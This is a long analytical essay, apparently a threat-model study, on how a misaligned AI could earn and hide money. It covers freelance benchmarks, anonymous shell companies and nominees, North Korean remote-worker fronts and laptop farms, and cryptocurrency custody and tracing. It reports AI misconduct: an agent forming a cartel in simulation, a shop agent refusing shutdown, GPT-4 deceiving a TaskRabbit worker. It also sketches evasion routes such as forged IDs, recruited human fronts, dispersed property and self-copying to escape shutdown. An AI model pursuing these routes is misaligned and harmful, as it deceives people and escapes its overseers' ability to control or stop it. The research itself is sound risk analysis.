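Freelance work needs no premises or stock, so it should suit an AI agent better than running a shop. The Remote Labor Index tests how well agents do freelance work. According to Epoch AI's description of the index, it uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's.

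The best score was 2.5 per cent when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a slightly higher July record of 16.1 per cent. The sixfold rise in nine months matters more than the score itself, and newer models have come out since.

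The average project was worth about $580, so by a rough calculation Fable 5 would have earned about $22,000 if clients had paid only for the 38 or so projects it got right. It had a budget of up to $150 per attempt, and spending all of that on all 240 projects would have cost $36,000. To break even, it would have had to spend no more than about $92 per project. In practice, an agent would learn which jobs it was good at and turn down the rest, which could make the business profitable even at this success rate.

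The test leaves out finding clients, agreeing on what they want and getting paid. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that its tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, while the 3D model it made was crude and misshapen. A client who paid based on the picture would probably want a refund after opening the model.

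There is one report of an AI agent supporting itself through such work. Someone gave six agents the task of covering their own costs, and five ran out of money. The sixth was still running after five months, funded by rewards for fixing software and sales of books it had written. The vendor blog Enterprise DNA, which repeats the story, warns that it comes from a single thread on X. Even if the story is true, it shows only that one agent stayed solvent for five months, not that it built up much wealth.

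### Competition

AI agents will probably get better at running businesses, and Petersson expects companies with almost no human staff to undercut existing firms. The first such company could do very well, but a second can rent the same model and undercut it.

Suppose a human designer charges $500 for a logo and an AI agent can make one just as good for $20 in computing costs. The first firm to notice charges $300 and makes $280 on each logo. A rival then charges $250, another charges $150, and soon logos sell for little more than $20. Customers gain a great deal, while the firms earn thin margins. If only one developer had a good enough model, it could raise its fees and take much of the remaining profit.

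A misaligned AI could escape this if it were clearly more capable than anything its competitors could rent, such as an unreleased model or one that had found a product nobody else could make. Its advantage would last until other developers caught up. It could also keep prices up by forming a cartel, as Fable 5 did in simulation, or cut its costs by running on stolen computing power, but then its income would no longer be lawful.

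### The owner's claim to the profit

If Luna ever makes a million dollars, the money will belong to Andon Labs. The company could pay it out to its shareholders, open more shops or replace Luna with a different model. An agent with other plans for the money could try to take it secretly, but that would be embezzlement, and the company would have access to the accounts and the right to go to court.

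A misaligned AI would probably do better to spend the money openly. Businesses often reinvest their profits, so an owner might happily approve more computing power, more contractors or a bigger budget for the agent, some of which could serve the agent's own ends. An owner is also likely to ask fewer questions of a manager that makes $8,000 a month than of one that loses about that much, as Luna has. The owner's legal right to the profit would then be a weak safeguard, because the owner would have to suspect something before using that right.

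The owner can still close the business if the agent accepts the instruction. During the Fortune test, a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand over to a human, and it refused. That is not very worrying, since a shop manager should not close the shop because a customer asks. Refusing the owner would be more worrying, but an owner who controls the lease, the card and the bank account could still cut off the agent's money.

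## Anonymous companies, nominees and secrecy jurisdictions

Andon Labs can cut off its shop manager's money because it knows which account the money is in. A misaligned AI's money would be safer in a shell company that nobody could trace back to the AI. Most shell companies have ordinary, legal purposes, such as holding shares in other companies. Criminals use them because an investigator who traces money to a company can get no further if nobody recorded who controls it.

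Company-formation firms set up and sell these companies, and many also supply nominees. International rules require someone to identify the customer, and in practice these firms are responsible for doing so. Three political scientists tested whether the firms comply.

### The email experiment

For *Global Shell Games*, a study published as a book in 2014, Findley, Nielson, Sharman and their assistants posed as 21 invented consultants. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, though later accounts give slightly different counts. Each consultant said he wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit liability and keep his affairs confidential. In nearly all the emails, they asked which identity documents the firm would need. The team never bought a company, because signing the papers in a false name would have been a crime.

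The researchers assigned twelve versions of the email to firms at random, so that differences in the replies would come from the email and not from the kind of firm. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he worked in government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and advised Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions cited the Financial Action Task Force's identification rule, warned of penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

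A firm passed if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. It passed in part if it asked for something weaker, such as an uncertified scan. In 48 per cent of their replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for none.

| Version of the email (international sample) | Emails sent | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
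|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Cited the rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Warned of penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Firms offered to deal with the corrupt-looking consultant without asking for ID about as often as with the harmless-looking one. They made fewer such offers to the apparent terrorist, but some firms still did. Reminding firms of the rule made no significant difference, so they do not seem to be breaking it out of ignorance.

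Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, report that offering to pay extra reduced compliance. Fewer firms asked for certified ID, but the share offering a company with no ID also fell, though not significantly, so the result is weak evidence that firms will sell anonymity for a bribe.

Some firms may have ignored the emails as a way of turning away suspicious customers. To check, the researchers sent the firms that hadn't replied a harmless note asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90 per cent ignored that too. A bigger limitation is that the experiment ended before any purchase, so some firms that asked for no identification by email might still have required a passport before accepting payment.

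### Rich countries and tax havens

The study also found that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer with no identity check, compared with 12 in developing countries and just under 8 in rich countries outside the havens. Allred, Findley and colleagues found the same pattern in a later analysis of 1,639 firms. Firms in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complied less than those in developing countries or tax havens.

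In a separate sample of US firms, 77 per cent of emails got no reply, but 41.5 per cent of the replies asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only ten US replies asked for certified documents. Mentioning that the US tax authority enforces disclosure reduced offers that required no identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails.

Poorer countries did better than rich ones, so cost does not explain the gap. Larger countries had pressed havens for years to tighten their rules. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions and found that by 2015 many havens had stricter rules on paper than the countries that had been criticising them. But strict rules were only loosely associated with good behaviour. The 2010 scores accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in how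 firms in different places had treated the invented consultants.

A secrecy jurisdiction's laws make it hard to learn who owns a company, but setting one up there can still require a passport. The firm that forms the company keeps a copy, and the secrecy comes from limits on who may see it. A human tax evader can supply a passport and worries about who will see the copy. An AI system has no passport to supply, so a Caribbean haven with a strict firm could be a worse place for it to form a company than a rich country where the firm asks for no identification.

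### The repeat and the test of banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a larger pool of firms. The share of emails that received an offer requiring no ID rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and the share that received a request for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Findley and colleagues interpret these changes cautiously because the two pools differed and some firms had closed between the experiments. Still, there was no sign of improvement after a decade in which governments had passed many rules.

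A company without a bank account is of limited use, so the researchers also tested banks. This time they formed twelve real companies and described them truthfully, but did not disclose the study. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that they approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Some of the companies were in places a bank should regard as risky, such as Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, and others were in Australia and New Zealand.

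*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that banks replied to 22.7 per cent of 15,563 emails. Under the rules, banks should look harder at riskier customers, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that they barely distinguished between riskier and safer ones. The amount of money on offer made no difference either, which counts against the idea that bankers knowingly take risks for profit. Findley, Nielson and Sharman think staff were following a routine. The clearest exceptions were the Pakistani companies and emails in which the owner refused to be identified. Banks refused both more often, but the banks that did engage were no more likely to demand the owner's documents.

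About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport would apparently have been enough. For an AI system with one human helper, this matters more than the insensitivity to risk, because the helper could send a genuine passport without claiming to own anything.

### Customers who exist only as text

The 21 consultants were fictitious, and firms could offer them companies without meeting them. A customer who deals only by email has to supply just a name and written messages, which an AI system can do as well as a person can.

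Better writing probably adds little, because the researchers put deliberate spelling mistakes in some of their emails and still got offers. The volume of emails matters more, because an AI agent could keep up thousands of conversations that once needed a team of research assistants.

Image generation may matter most. The study already treated uncertified documents as easier to fake, and in November 2024 FinCEN warned US banks about customers using AI-generated identity documents and faces. If a scan no longer proves much, the firms that passed in part are not much safer than those that failed, and the worrying figure from the first experiment is closer to 48 per cent than to 22. Video calls are not a fully reliable check either. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

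Certified copies are harder to get around, because a notary or lawyer is supposed to have seen the original and often the person. An AI system would need a human to appear in person, or a dishonest notary. Firms and banks also have better software for spotting fakes than they had in 2011. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an AI system as the customer, so it is unclear whether forgery or detection has improved more.

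### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The case of Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, shows how much money can pass through anonymous companies when a bank fails to check them. In 2007 Danske bought a Finnish bank with a subsidiary in Estonia, which became a Danske branch the next year. The subsidiary brought several thousand customers who lived or had their companies outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries.

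The law firm Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), written for the bank, counts about 10,000 non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. About €200 billion flowed through their accounts in that time. The campaign group Global Witness says this was more than nine times Estonia's GDP.

The €200 billion is all the money that passed through these customers' accounts, lawful or not. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of it to be suspicious but could not say how much. The total is also far larger than what the customers held at the branch. They had €1.0 billion on deposit at the end of 2014, and money that left the branch could return and be counted twice. The case is good evidence that anonymous companies can move vast sums, but weaker evidence that anyone can secretly accumulate them.

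The customers' three most common countries of registration or residence were Russia, Britain and the British Virgin Islands. British partnerships were prominent in the worst episodes. Six of them made the vast majority of the payments that the investigators could link to one suspected Azerbaijani scheme. The branch also had 53 Danish partnerships as customers, which shared seven addresses in Copenhagen and mostly had the same directors. The investigators judged all 53 suspicious.

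The branch often did not know who owned its customers. Some customers were unregulated middlemen who made payments for clients the bank could not name. If one of those clients had been an AI system, nobody at the branch could have noticed.

Danske's head office knew little about the branch, which had its own computer system and kept many of its records in Estonian or Russian. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's system because it would cost too much. Staff generally checked incoming payments by hand, if at all. They reported 653 of the 10,000 customers to the authorities, and Estonia's financial intelligence unit asked about 1,007, but the payments continued.

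### How the branch came undone

Danske received its first warnings about its Estonian branch in 2007, when Estonia's financial regulator criticised the branch's checks and Russia's central bank wrote that customers were making doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly". In 2013 JP Morgan stopped dealing with the branch because of its foreign customers. Head office grasped the problem only in early 2014, after a whistleblower's report and an internal audit.

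The Estonian regulator, Finantsinspektsioon, inspected the branch in 2014 and in 2015 ordered it to fix its controls. Danske then shut the business, closing the last accounts in early 2016. The public took little notice until 2017.

The investigators considered 42 employees and agents suspicious, and Danske Bank reported eight former employees to the police. The bank says the Estonian police detained ten former employees in December 2018. Its chief executive and chairman left. In 2019 the Estonian regulator ordered the bank to leave the country.

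*Danske Bank to Pay $2 Billion Fine for Defrauding US Banks* (Shome, 2022) reports that $160 billion of the customers' money passed through US banks. Danske lied to those banks about the branch's controls, and in 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. The US Department of Justice announced a forfeiture of $2.059 billion, with about $850 million credited for payments to other authorities. National Law Review's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay More Than $2 Billion* (2022) reports that the bank also agreed to pay $413 million to settle with the US securities regulator.

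These penalties were several times what the branch had earned from the customers. Danske Bank puts its gross income from them at about 1.5 billion kroner (€200 million), or roughly €1 for every €1,000 they moved, so access to the banking system was cheap. The bank paid the penalties, and by then most of the customers' money had gone elsewhere.

Danske has since put far more people on the problem. In 2019 its systems raised 286,000 alarms about unusual behaviour, and the bank sent 16,489 reports to the authorities, about one for every 17 alarms. Customers like those in Estonia would find it harder to use the bank now, though staff still have to judge correctly which alarms to report.

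### Registers and rules up to December 2026

The Financial Action Task Force's ownership standard, revised in 2022, requires countries to ban new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. Countries must also license nominees or make them disclose that they are acting for someone else. The experiments all predate this revision, so they can't show whether it works.

In the United States, by contrast, the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners in March 2025, and the exemption is now permanent. Only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report. The exemption therefore covers the companies that American firms set up, and in the experiment those firms were among the most willing to skip identity checks.

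EU countries keep central registers of company owners. Anyone could search them until November 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled that open access violated privacy. EU laws passed in 2024 give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, and let registrars check what companies tell them. From July 2027, nominees across the EU will have to disclose whom they act for. A new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority started work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and is due to supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms directly from 2028. It should catch cases in which a bank's head office overlooks a foreign branch.

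A register is only as reliable as the checks on its entries. Findley and colleagues found that the British register had accepted a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began to require identity checks on directors and controlling owners in November 2025, which should keep out entries like this and most invented consultants. The checks would do much less to stop a nominee with a real passport from lying about whose company it is.

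### The people inside the structure

Anyone who hides behind a nominee has to trust that person. On paper the nominee owns the shares or runs the company, and may be able to sell it or empty its account. A human owner can enforce a private contract with the nominee or threaten them. An AI system could not sue, and a nominee who learned that the client was software might reasonably decide to keep the money. The AI could pay regular fees that are worth more over time than the money the nominee could steal, but this gets harder as the account grows.

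Nominees and addresses also cost money, so people who sell companies reuse them. Of the 6,200 customers that Danske's investigators had examined by 2018, they suspected about 3,500 mainly because of shared addresses or other details, such as phone numbers. An AI system that bought its companies from the same sellers would also show up in searches for shared details.

The people and firms that supply anonymous companies are exposed too. In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak from the company-formation firm Mossack Fonseca, revealed the owners of many secret companies, and the firm later closed. In October 2026 an Estonian businessman known as the king of shelf companies (ready-made companies held for sale) lost his last appeal against the anti-money-laundering bureau, which had found that his business reputation does not meet the legal standard (Деловые ведомости, *Госсуд принял окончательное решение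 относительно короля эстонских полочных фирм*, 2026).

These weaknesses would hurt an AI system less than a human criminal in one respect. If a nominee who confesses knows only an email address and a monthly payment, the AI may lose a company and an account without the police learning that an AI was involved. It could then start again with another nominee, even if the first went to prison.

Confessions and leaks also tend to come late. At Danske, the whistleblower's report came about seven years after the first warnings. *Nordea brød loven* (Hagemann-Nielsen and Muff, 2026) reports that Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, did not get a verdict on its 2012–2015 breaches of money-laundering law until November 2026, and that it won most of the case. Such delays would help an AI system that needed the money for only two or three years, but it could not rely on them, because a single suspicious bank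 clerk can block an account in an afternoon.

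## North Korea's remote workers and the people who front for them

North Korea sends programmers abroad to take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names. They are probably the closest human parallel to a misaligned AI trying to earn money. Their employers only meet them online, and US sanctions make it illegal to pay them. They depend on fronts, many of them Americans, who lend an identity, an address or a bank account. Some of these fronts have work to do nearly every day, whereas a company nominee may only have to sign a few papers a year.

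### How much the workers earn

The workers brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. SecurityWeek gives a lower range of $250 million to $600 million a year, which My Privacy Blog attributes to the United Nations. SecurityWeek puts the workforce at roughly 3,000 people abroad and another 1,000 inside North Korea.

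These figures are hard to reconcile, because 4,000 workers earning $800 million would average $200,000 each. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* mentions individuals making up to $300,000 a year, so some do earn that much. But *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes six workers who had earned at least $750,000 between them since 2025, or about $125,000 each in nearly two years. That total is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out the higher average. There may be more than 4,000 workers, or the $800 million may include other income, such as money they extort from former employers.

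The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the state takes 85 to 90 per cent of the workers' earnings. In 2018, a former worker told Bloomberg Businessweek about a crowded house in north-eastern China where each man had to earn up to $100,000 a year and could keep less than a tenth. Many workers still live in China or Russia, and *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) cites a UN report that found hundreds more in Laos, Cambodia and other countries.

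### The case of Christina Chapman

In March 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman to "be the U.S. face" of a company that found American jobs for overseas programmers. She was working with them by October and continued for three years.

According to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, employers posted laptops to Chapman's home believing that their new recruit lived there, and she kept the machines running so that workers abroad could use them. Investigators call such a place a laptop farm. She sent other laptops overseas, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also helped with employment paperwork, forged the signatures on pay cheques, deposited them in her own bank account and passed the money on.

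By the time Chapman was sentenced, investigators had counted 68 stolen identities, 309 US companies and two foreign companies. The companies included a television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. The workers' revenue was at least $6.8 million according to the indictment, but the Justice Department raised the figure to over $17.1 million, or about $55,000 per company, when Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025.

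Chapman's own share was about 1 per cent. The court ordered her to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports is the amount she had charged the workers. *The Facilitators* (2026), an article by the data security firm Rubrik about a podcast on the scheme, says she averaged $4,900 a month, which comes to $176,400 over three years. Her lawyer puts the total at under $160,000. Fox News gives a figure of at least $800,000, which does not fit the others.

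Many people had a chance to notice the fraud. Employers reported the workers' wages to the tax authority under the stolen names, including more than $950,000 under one person's name, which created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people. Any of them could have complained about being taxed on wages they had never received. Chapman's bank also seems to have turned down at least one cheque, made out to somebody who did not exist.

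Government agencies did better than private employers. The workers tried three times to get contract jobs at federal agencies. Two of the jobs required fingerprints, and neither applicant provided them. In the third case, the new contractor joined staff meetings but could say little beyond his name, and within a week the agency decided to drop him.

It is unclear what first led investigators to Chapman. Fox News reports that investigators noticed dozens of remote hires who all gave the same Arizona address. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* describes a man who sold false accounts to some of the same workers, so an inquiry into either him or Chapman could have led to the other. In October 2023 agents searched her home and seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had kept notes of the employer and identity that went with each one.

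In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering conspiracy. She also had to forfeit $284,556 meant for the North Koreans, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). That is less than 2 per cent of what the workers had earned through her, and most of the rest had presumably left the country.

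### What other fronts did and earned

Chapman's fee was low even for this business. Two men from New Jersey, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received a higher share, according to the Justice Department, and Court Watch describes a front named Vong who did even better. Rubrik's article describes one of the worst-paid fronts, a young woman it calls Lexi.

| Front | What they supplied | Pay | Outcome |
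|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Home, bank account, paperwork | $176,850, about 1% of the revenue | 8½ years in prison |
| The two Wangs and four other Americans | Homes, shell companies and company accounts | Nearly $700,000, under 14% of the revenue | 9 years for Kejia Wang, 7 years 8 months for Zhenxing Wang |
| Vong | His own name on job applications | 30% of the salary | Described the scheme to the FBI under questioning |
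| Lexi, 21, from Cincinnati | Home address and internet connection | $100 a month | Reported herself to the FBI |

Vong could probably ask for more because he applied for the jobs as himself, which made him harder to replace than someone who only plugs in a laptop. Even in the most expensive of these arrangements, the workers' side kept 70 per cent of the salary.

The Wangs' case connects this scheme to the anonymous companies described in the last section, because millions of dollars from deceived employers passed through accounts held by the Wangs' shell companies. When the authorities seized 29 accounts in June 2025, they found only tens of thousands of dollars in them.

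### Raids and how the workers adapted

US authorities have raided laptop farms on a growing scale. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced operations in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 devices. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) covers an indictment that followed in October. Prosecutors allege that the group behind the scheme held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 to 2025 and collected about $3 million.

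The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the Texas operation, expects it to have only a limited effect. The FBI says the workers have already adapted by spreading their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that a single raid seizes fewer of them. They also pay Americans to appear in interviews and even to give fingerprints, which weakens the check that had stopped them at the federal agencies. The $800 million estimate is for 2024, before most of these raids, so it can't show whether enforcement has reduced the total.

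Employers could screen remote applicants more strictly, but the FBI warns that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker and that aggressive filters would shut out honest applicants. An AI system posing as a remote worker would also benefit from employers' reluctance to screen strictly, as long as they want to hire people they have never met.

### AI tools and AI agents that hire people

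The workers already use AI to seem more like the people they impersonate. The Week's *The Hermit Kingdom's laptop warriors* reports that AI helps them answer interview questions, imitate an American accent or alter their faces on screen, and later make small talk about Thanksgiving and American football. Lexi's laptop belonged to an invented employee with an AI-generated photograph and biography. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned a North Korean company that it accuses of helping workers use AI to get hired.

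There is less evidence that AI does the jobs. The FBI reports that North Korean workers increasingly hand their assignments to freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and nearby countries for a fraction of the salary. If AI agents could reliably do the whole job, the workers would have little reason to pay freelancers. They may still use freelancers because employers want a person who can talk on camera, or because they don't have access to the best models.

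AI agents have also hired people. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have impaired vision. Researchers carried out the steps on the model's behalf. Luna recruited the clerks for its shop in San Francisco, though Andon Labs employed them. There seem to be no documented cases of an AI agent paying a stranger to sign for it or lend it an identity.

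### What would be easier and harder for an AI

A North Korean programmer can hold several jobs, but the need for sleep limits how many. An AI system could run thousands of identities at once, in fluent English, and would need computing power but no salary. Its main constraint would be finding people to front for it. To earn $800 million a year from jobs paying $100,000 each, it would need 8,000 jobs. That would take about 90 fronts if each kept 90 laptops at home, as Chapman did, or 800 if each kept ten. Rubrik's article cites an estimate that between 75 and 200 laptop farms now operate in the United States, so an operation with 90 fronts, at least, would be feasible.

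Running so many identities would leave patterns. CrowdStrike noticed that the North Koreans had reused one disguised device across several jobs, and thousands of employees running on the same model might share habits too. The salaries might also dry up once employers could openly rent an equally good AI agent for far less.

North Korea's greatest advantage over an AI system is having somewhere to send the money. A state can hold reserves, pay staff and buy missile parts without asking a bank's permission for each step. North Korea also has a network of people who move money for it. One Vietnamese businessman converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years, and the Treasury thinks another man let a sanctioned North Korean open bank accounts under his name. An AI system would have to find such people itself, and then find a use for the money that did not require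 another person to front for it.

The state can also discipline its workers. Greig reports that the leader of one group in Russia had to make sure the others met their earnings targets. Copies of one AI system would not need such a supervisor if they shared the same goals.

An American prison sentence is little threat to an AI system or to a programmer in Pyongyang. Prosecutions have mostly reached the people who front for the programmers, and eight of the defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026. Discovery could still be worse for the AI, because a programmer named by prosecutors can apply for another job under a new identity. A developer who found its model taking jobs under a false identity could shut it down or retrain it, unless the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

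### Whether fronts stay loyal

Some of these fronts stayed for years. Vong worked with his contact for four years, and they became friendly enough to chat about world politics. Chapman complained about the risks but did not leave. In August 2023 she told a group of workers that she could go to federal prison for falsifying government forms, and asked them to find someone else to fill the forms in, though she was still willing to post them. A month later a worker wanted her assistant to collect a security badge from an aerospace company. She realised the worker was using a stolen identity and objected that the errand was illegal, but in October she accepted $200 for it.

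However, court records are a biased sample. If a front pocketed a pay cheque and stopped answering messages, the worker could hardly go to the police, so nobody would hear about it. According to the FBI's warning, workers have threatened Americans with violence to keep them in the scheme, and have paid people to turn up at the homes of laptop hosts, which suggests that some fronts do quit or steal.

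Many fronts are loyal only because they don't know they work for North Korea. One researcher quoted by Rubrik estimates that about half don't know. Lexi's recruiter spent weeks asking about her day and her hopes of becoming a writer before he mentioned a laptop. She was suspicious enough to cover its camera with tape, but she needed the money. The night after a journalist knocked on her door, she filed a report with the FBI.

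An AI agent could give that kind of attention to thousands of lonely or indebted people at the same time. It might also find fronts who knew they were working for an AI and didn't mind, like Andy Ayrey, who looked after Truth Terminal's money. If the business were lawful, they might not be breaking any law and would have less reason to confess.

### What a front can do with legal title

Chapman's fees indicate roughly when a front would gain by stealing. In March 2023 a worker offered her 30 per cent for handling a cheque for about $3,800. Stealing the whole cheque would have gained her less than a month's fees and could have ended those fees for good. The $284,556 she later forfeited equalled nearly five years of fees. If she held all of it at once, she would have done better financially to keep it and disappear.

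North Korea limits this risk by moving money on quickly. An AI system that wanted to build up property in the United States, such as a data centre, could not do the same, because somebody has to remain the owner. The owner could sell the building, borrow against it or lock the AI out. Even a loyal owner could die and leave it to someone else, or lose half of it in a divorce. A contract would protect the AI only if another person or company could sue to enforce it, and that person, or whoever ran the company, could also stop cooperating.

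The AI could divide its property among many fronts, so that no single betrayal would ruin it. If it spread $50 million evenly over 100 people and five of them stole their share each year, it would lose $2.5 million a year, which a reasonably profitable business could afford. A front who informed on the AI would be a greater danger, because the police might then trace some of the other 99.

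## The Bybit theft: holding, tracing and freezing cryptocurrency

An AI system that held its own money would not have to trust a front with it. Cryptocurrency makes this possible, because anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can spend what is in the wallet. North Korean hackers have tested the limits of this freedom with much larger sums than any AI system is known to have held. They took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 and more than $6 billion from Binance, a larger exchange, in October 2026.

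### A key is a number

Self-custody means holding cryptocurrency with one's own secret key, without a bank or exchange. For Bitcoin the secret key is a whole number, which software picks at random from about 10^77 possibilities. The software then uses the secret number k to calculate a public key K:

K = k × G

Here G is a fixed point on a curve that all users share. This special kind of multiplication is easy to do but, as far as anyone has shown, impractical to undo on an ordinary computer. To make a payment, the holder signs it using k, and the computers that run the network check the signature using K. They also check that the wallet has enough money, but not who the holder is.

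The best general method known for computing k from K takes about 2^128 steps. At a trillion steps a second, this would take several hundred million times the age of the universe. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The companies named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether Bitcoin is affected.

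A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second, without a date of birth, a passport or anyone's approval. The wallet can then do much of what a bank account does.

Keeping the key secret is harder for an AI system than for a person, who can memorise it or lock it in a drawer. An AI agent usually runs on a company's servers. If it stores the key in its notes, anyone at the company who reads them can take the money, and the AI could not sue to get it back. Every copy of the agent that has the key can also spend the whole balance. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and developers from Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group, ran a chatbot inside sealed hardware that was meant to hide its passwords and wallet key even from the people who had built it. Truth Terminal had no such protection, because its maker held the key.

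### The public ledger

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain that anyone can read. If a thief moves 100 coins from an exchange to wallet A, then sends 60 of them to wallet B and 40 to wallet C, all three payments are visible that day and ten years later. The record doesn't identify the thief, because it contains only addresses and amounts.

Tracing firms sell data that attaches names to cryptocurrency addresses. TRM Labs' *TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack* (2025) describes how, when the Bybit theft became known, the firm marked the thieves' addresses as stolen funds and grouped them under the label "Bybit Exploiter Feb 2025". Exchanges that subscribe to such a service get a warning when money from those addresses arrives. An investigator tracing bank transfers, by contrast, normally has to ask each bank in the chain for its records,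 and some may be slow to respond or abroad.

But an investigator who knows exactly which wallet holds the stolen coins may still have no way to move them, because that requires the secret key. A judge can order the holder to hand over the key, but has little power to enforce the order if the holder is in North Korea.

### Where identity comes back in

Most people who want to turn cryptocurrency into dollars use an exchange, which in most rich countries has to follow know-your-customer rules much as a bank does. The holder must then provide an identity, so what earlier sections said about fronts and false documents applies here too.

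The exchanges' checks have gaps. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that an address at Binance had received more than $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at the US exchange Coinbase. The Treasury has attributed the address to a money launderer for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. ICIJ also found that a Russian who specialised in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at HTX, another large exchange.

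Stablecoin issuers can also intervene. The company that issues a dollar stablecoin promises to redeem the tokens and can usually freeze them in any wallet, including one in self-custody. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that not all the wallets issuers froze after the Binance theft belonged to the hackers, and warns ordinary holders that contact with tainted money could put their own tokens at risk. An AI system could therefore keep its savings in stablecoins without needing anyone to approve an account, but the issuer could still block its access to them.

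### The theft from Bybit

The hackers took the money on 21 February 2025, nearly all of it in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It came from a cold wallet, a wallet whose keys an exchange keeps offline for safety. The hackers had tampered with software from an outside supplier, so that Bybit's staff approved a transfer different from the one they saw on their screens.

On 26 February the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and named the operation TraderTraitor. The tracing firm Elliptic had already made the same link, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. Within a week, the public knew who had the money, and anyone could look up which wallets it was in. Bybit offered a bounty of 10 per cent of any funds people helped it recover.

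Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals of how much of the stolen money was still traceable, how much had "gone dark" and how much had been frozen.

| Date of count | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 89% | 8% | 3.5% |
| 21 April 2025 | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| Later count on Bybit's bounty site | Under 40%, including frozen money | Over 60% | Not given separately |

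The first row comes from *Bybit Can’t Trace $280M in Stolen ETH Anymore* (Shome, 2025), which also reports that the hackers had by then converted 83 per cent of the ether and spread it over 6,954 Bitcoin wallets, an average of well over $100,000 each. The second and third rows come from Zhou's later posts. The last comes from The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack*, which puts the amount that had gone dark at more than $868 million.

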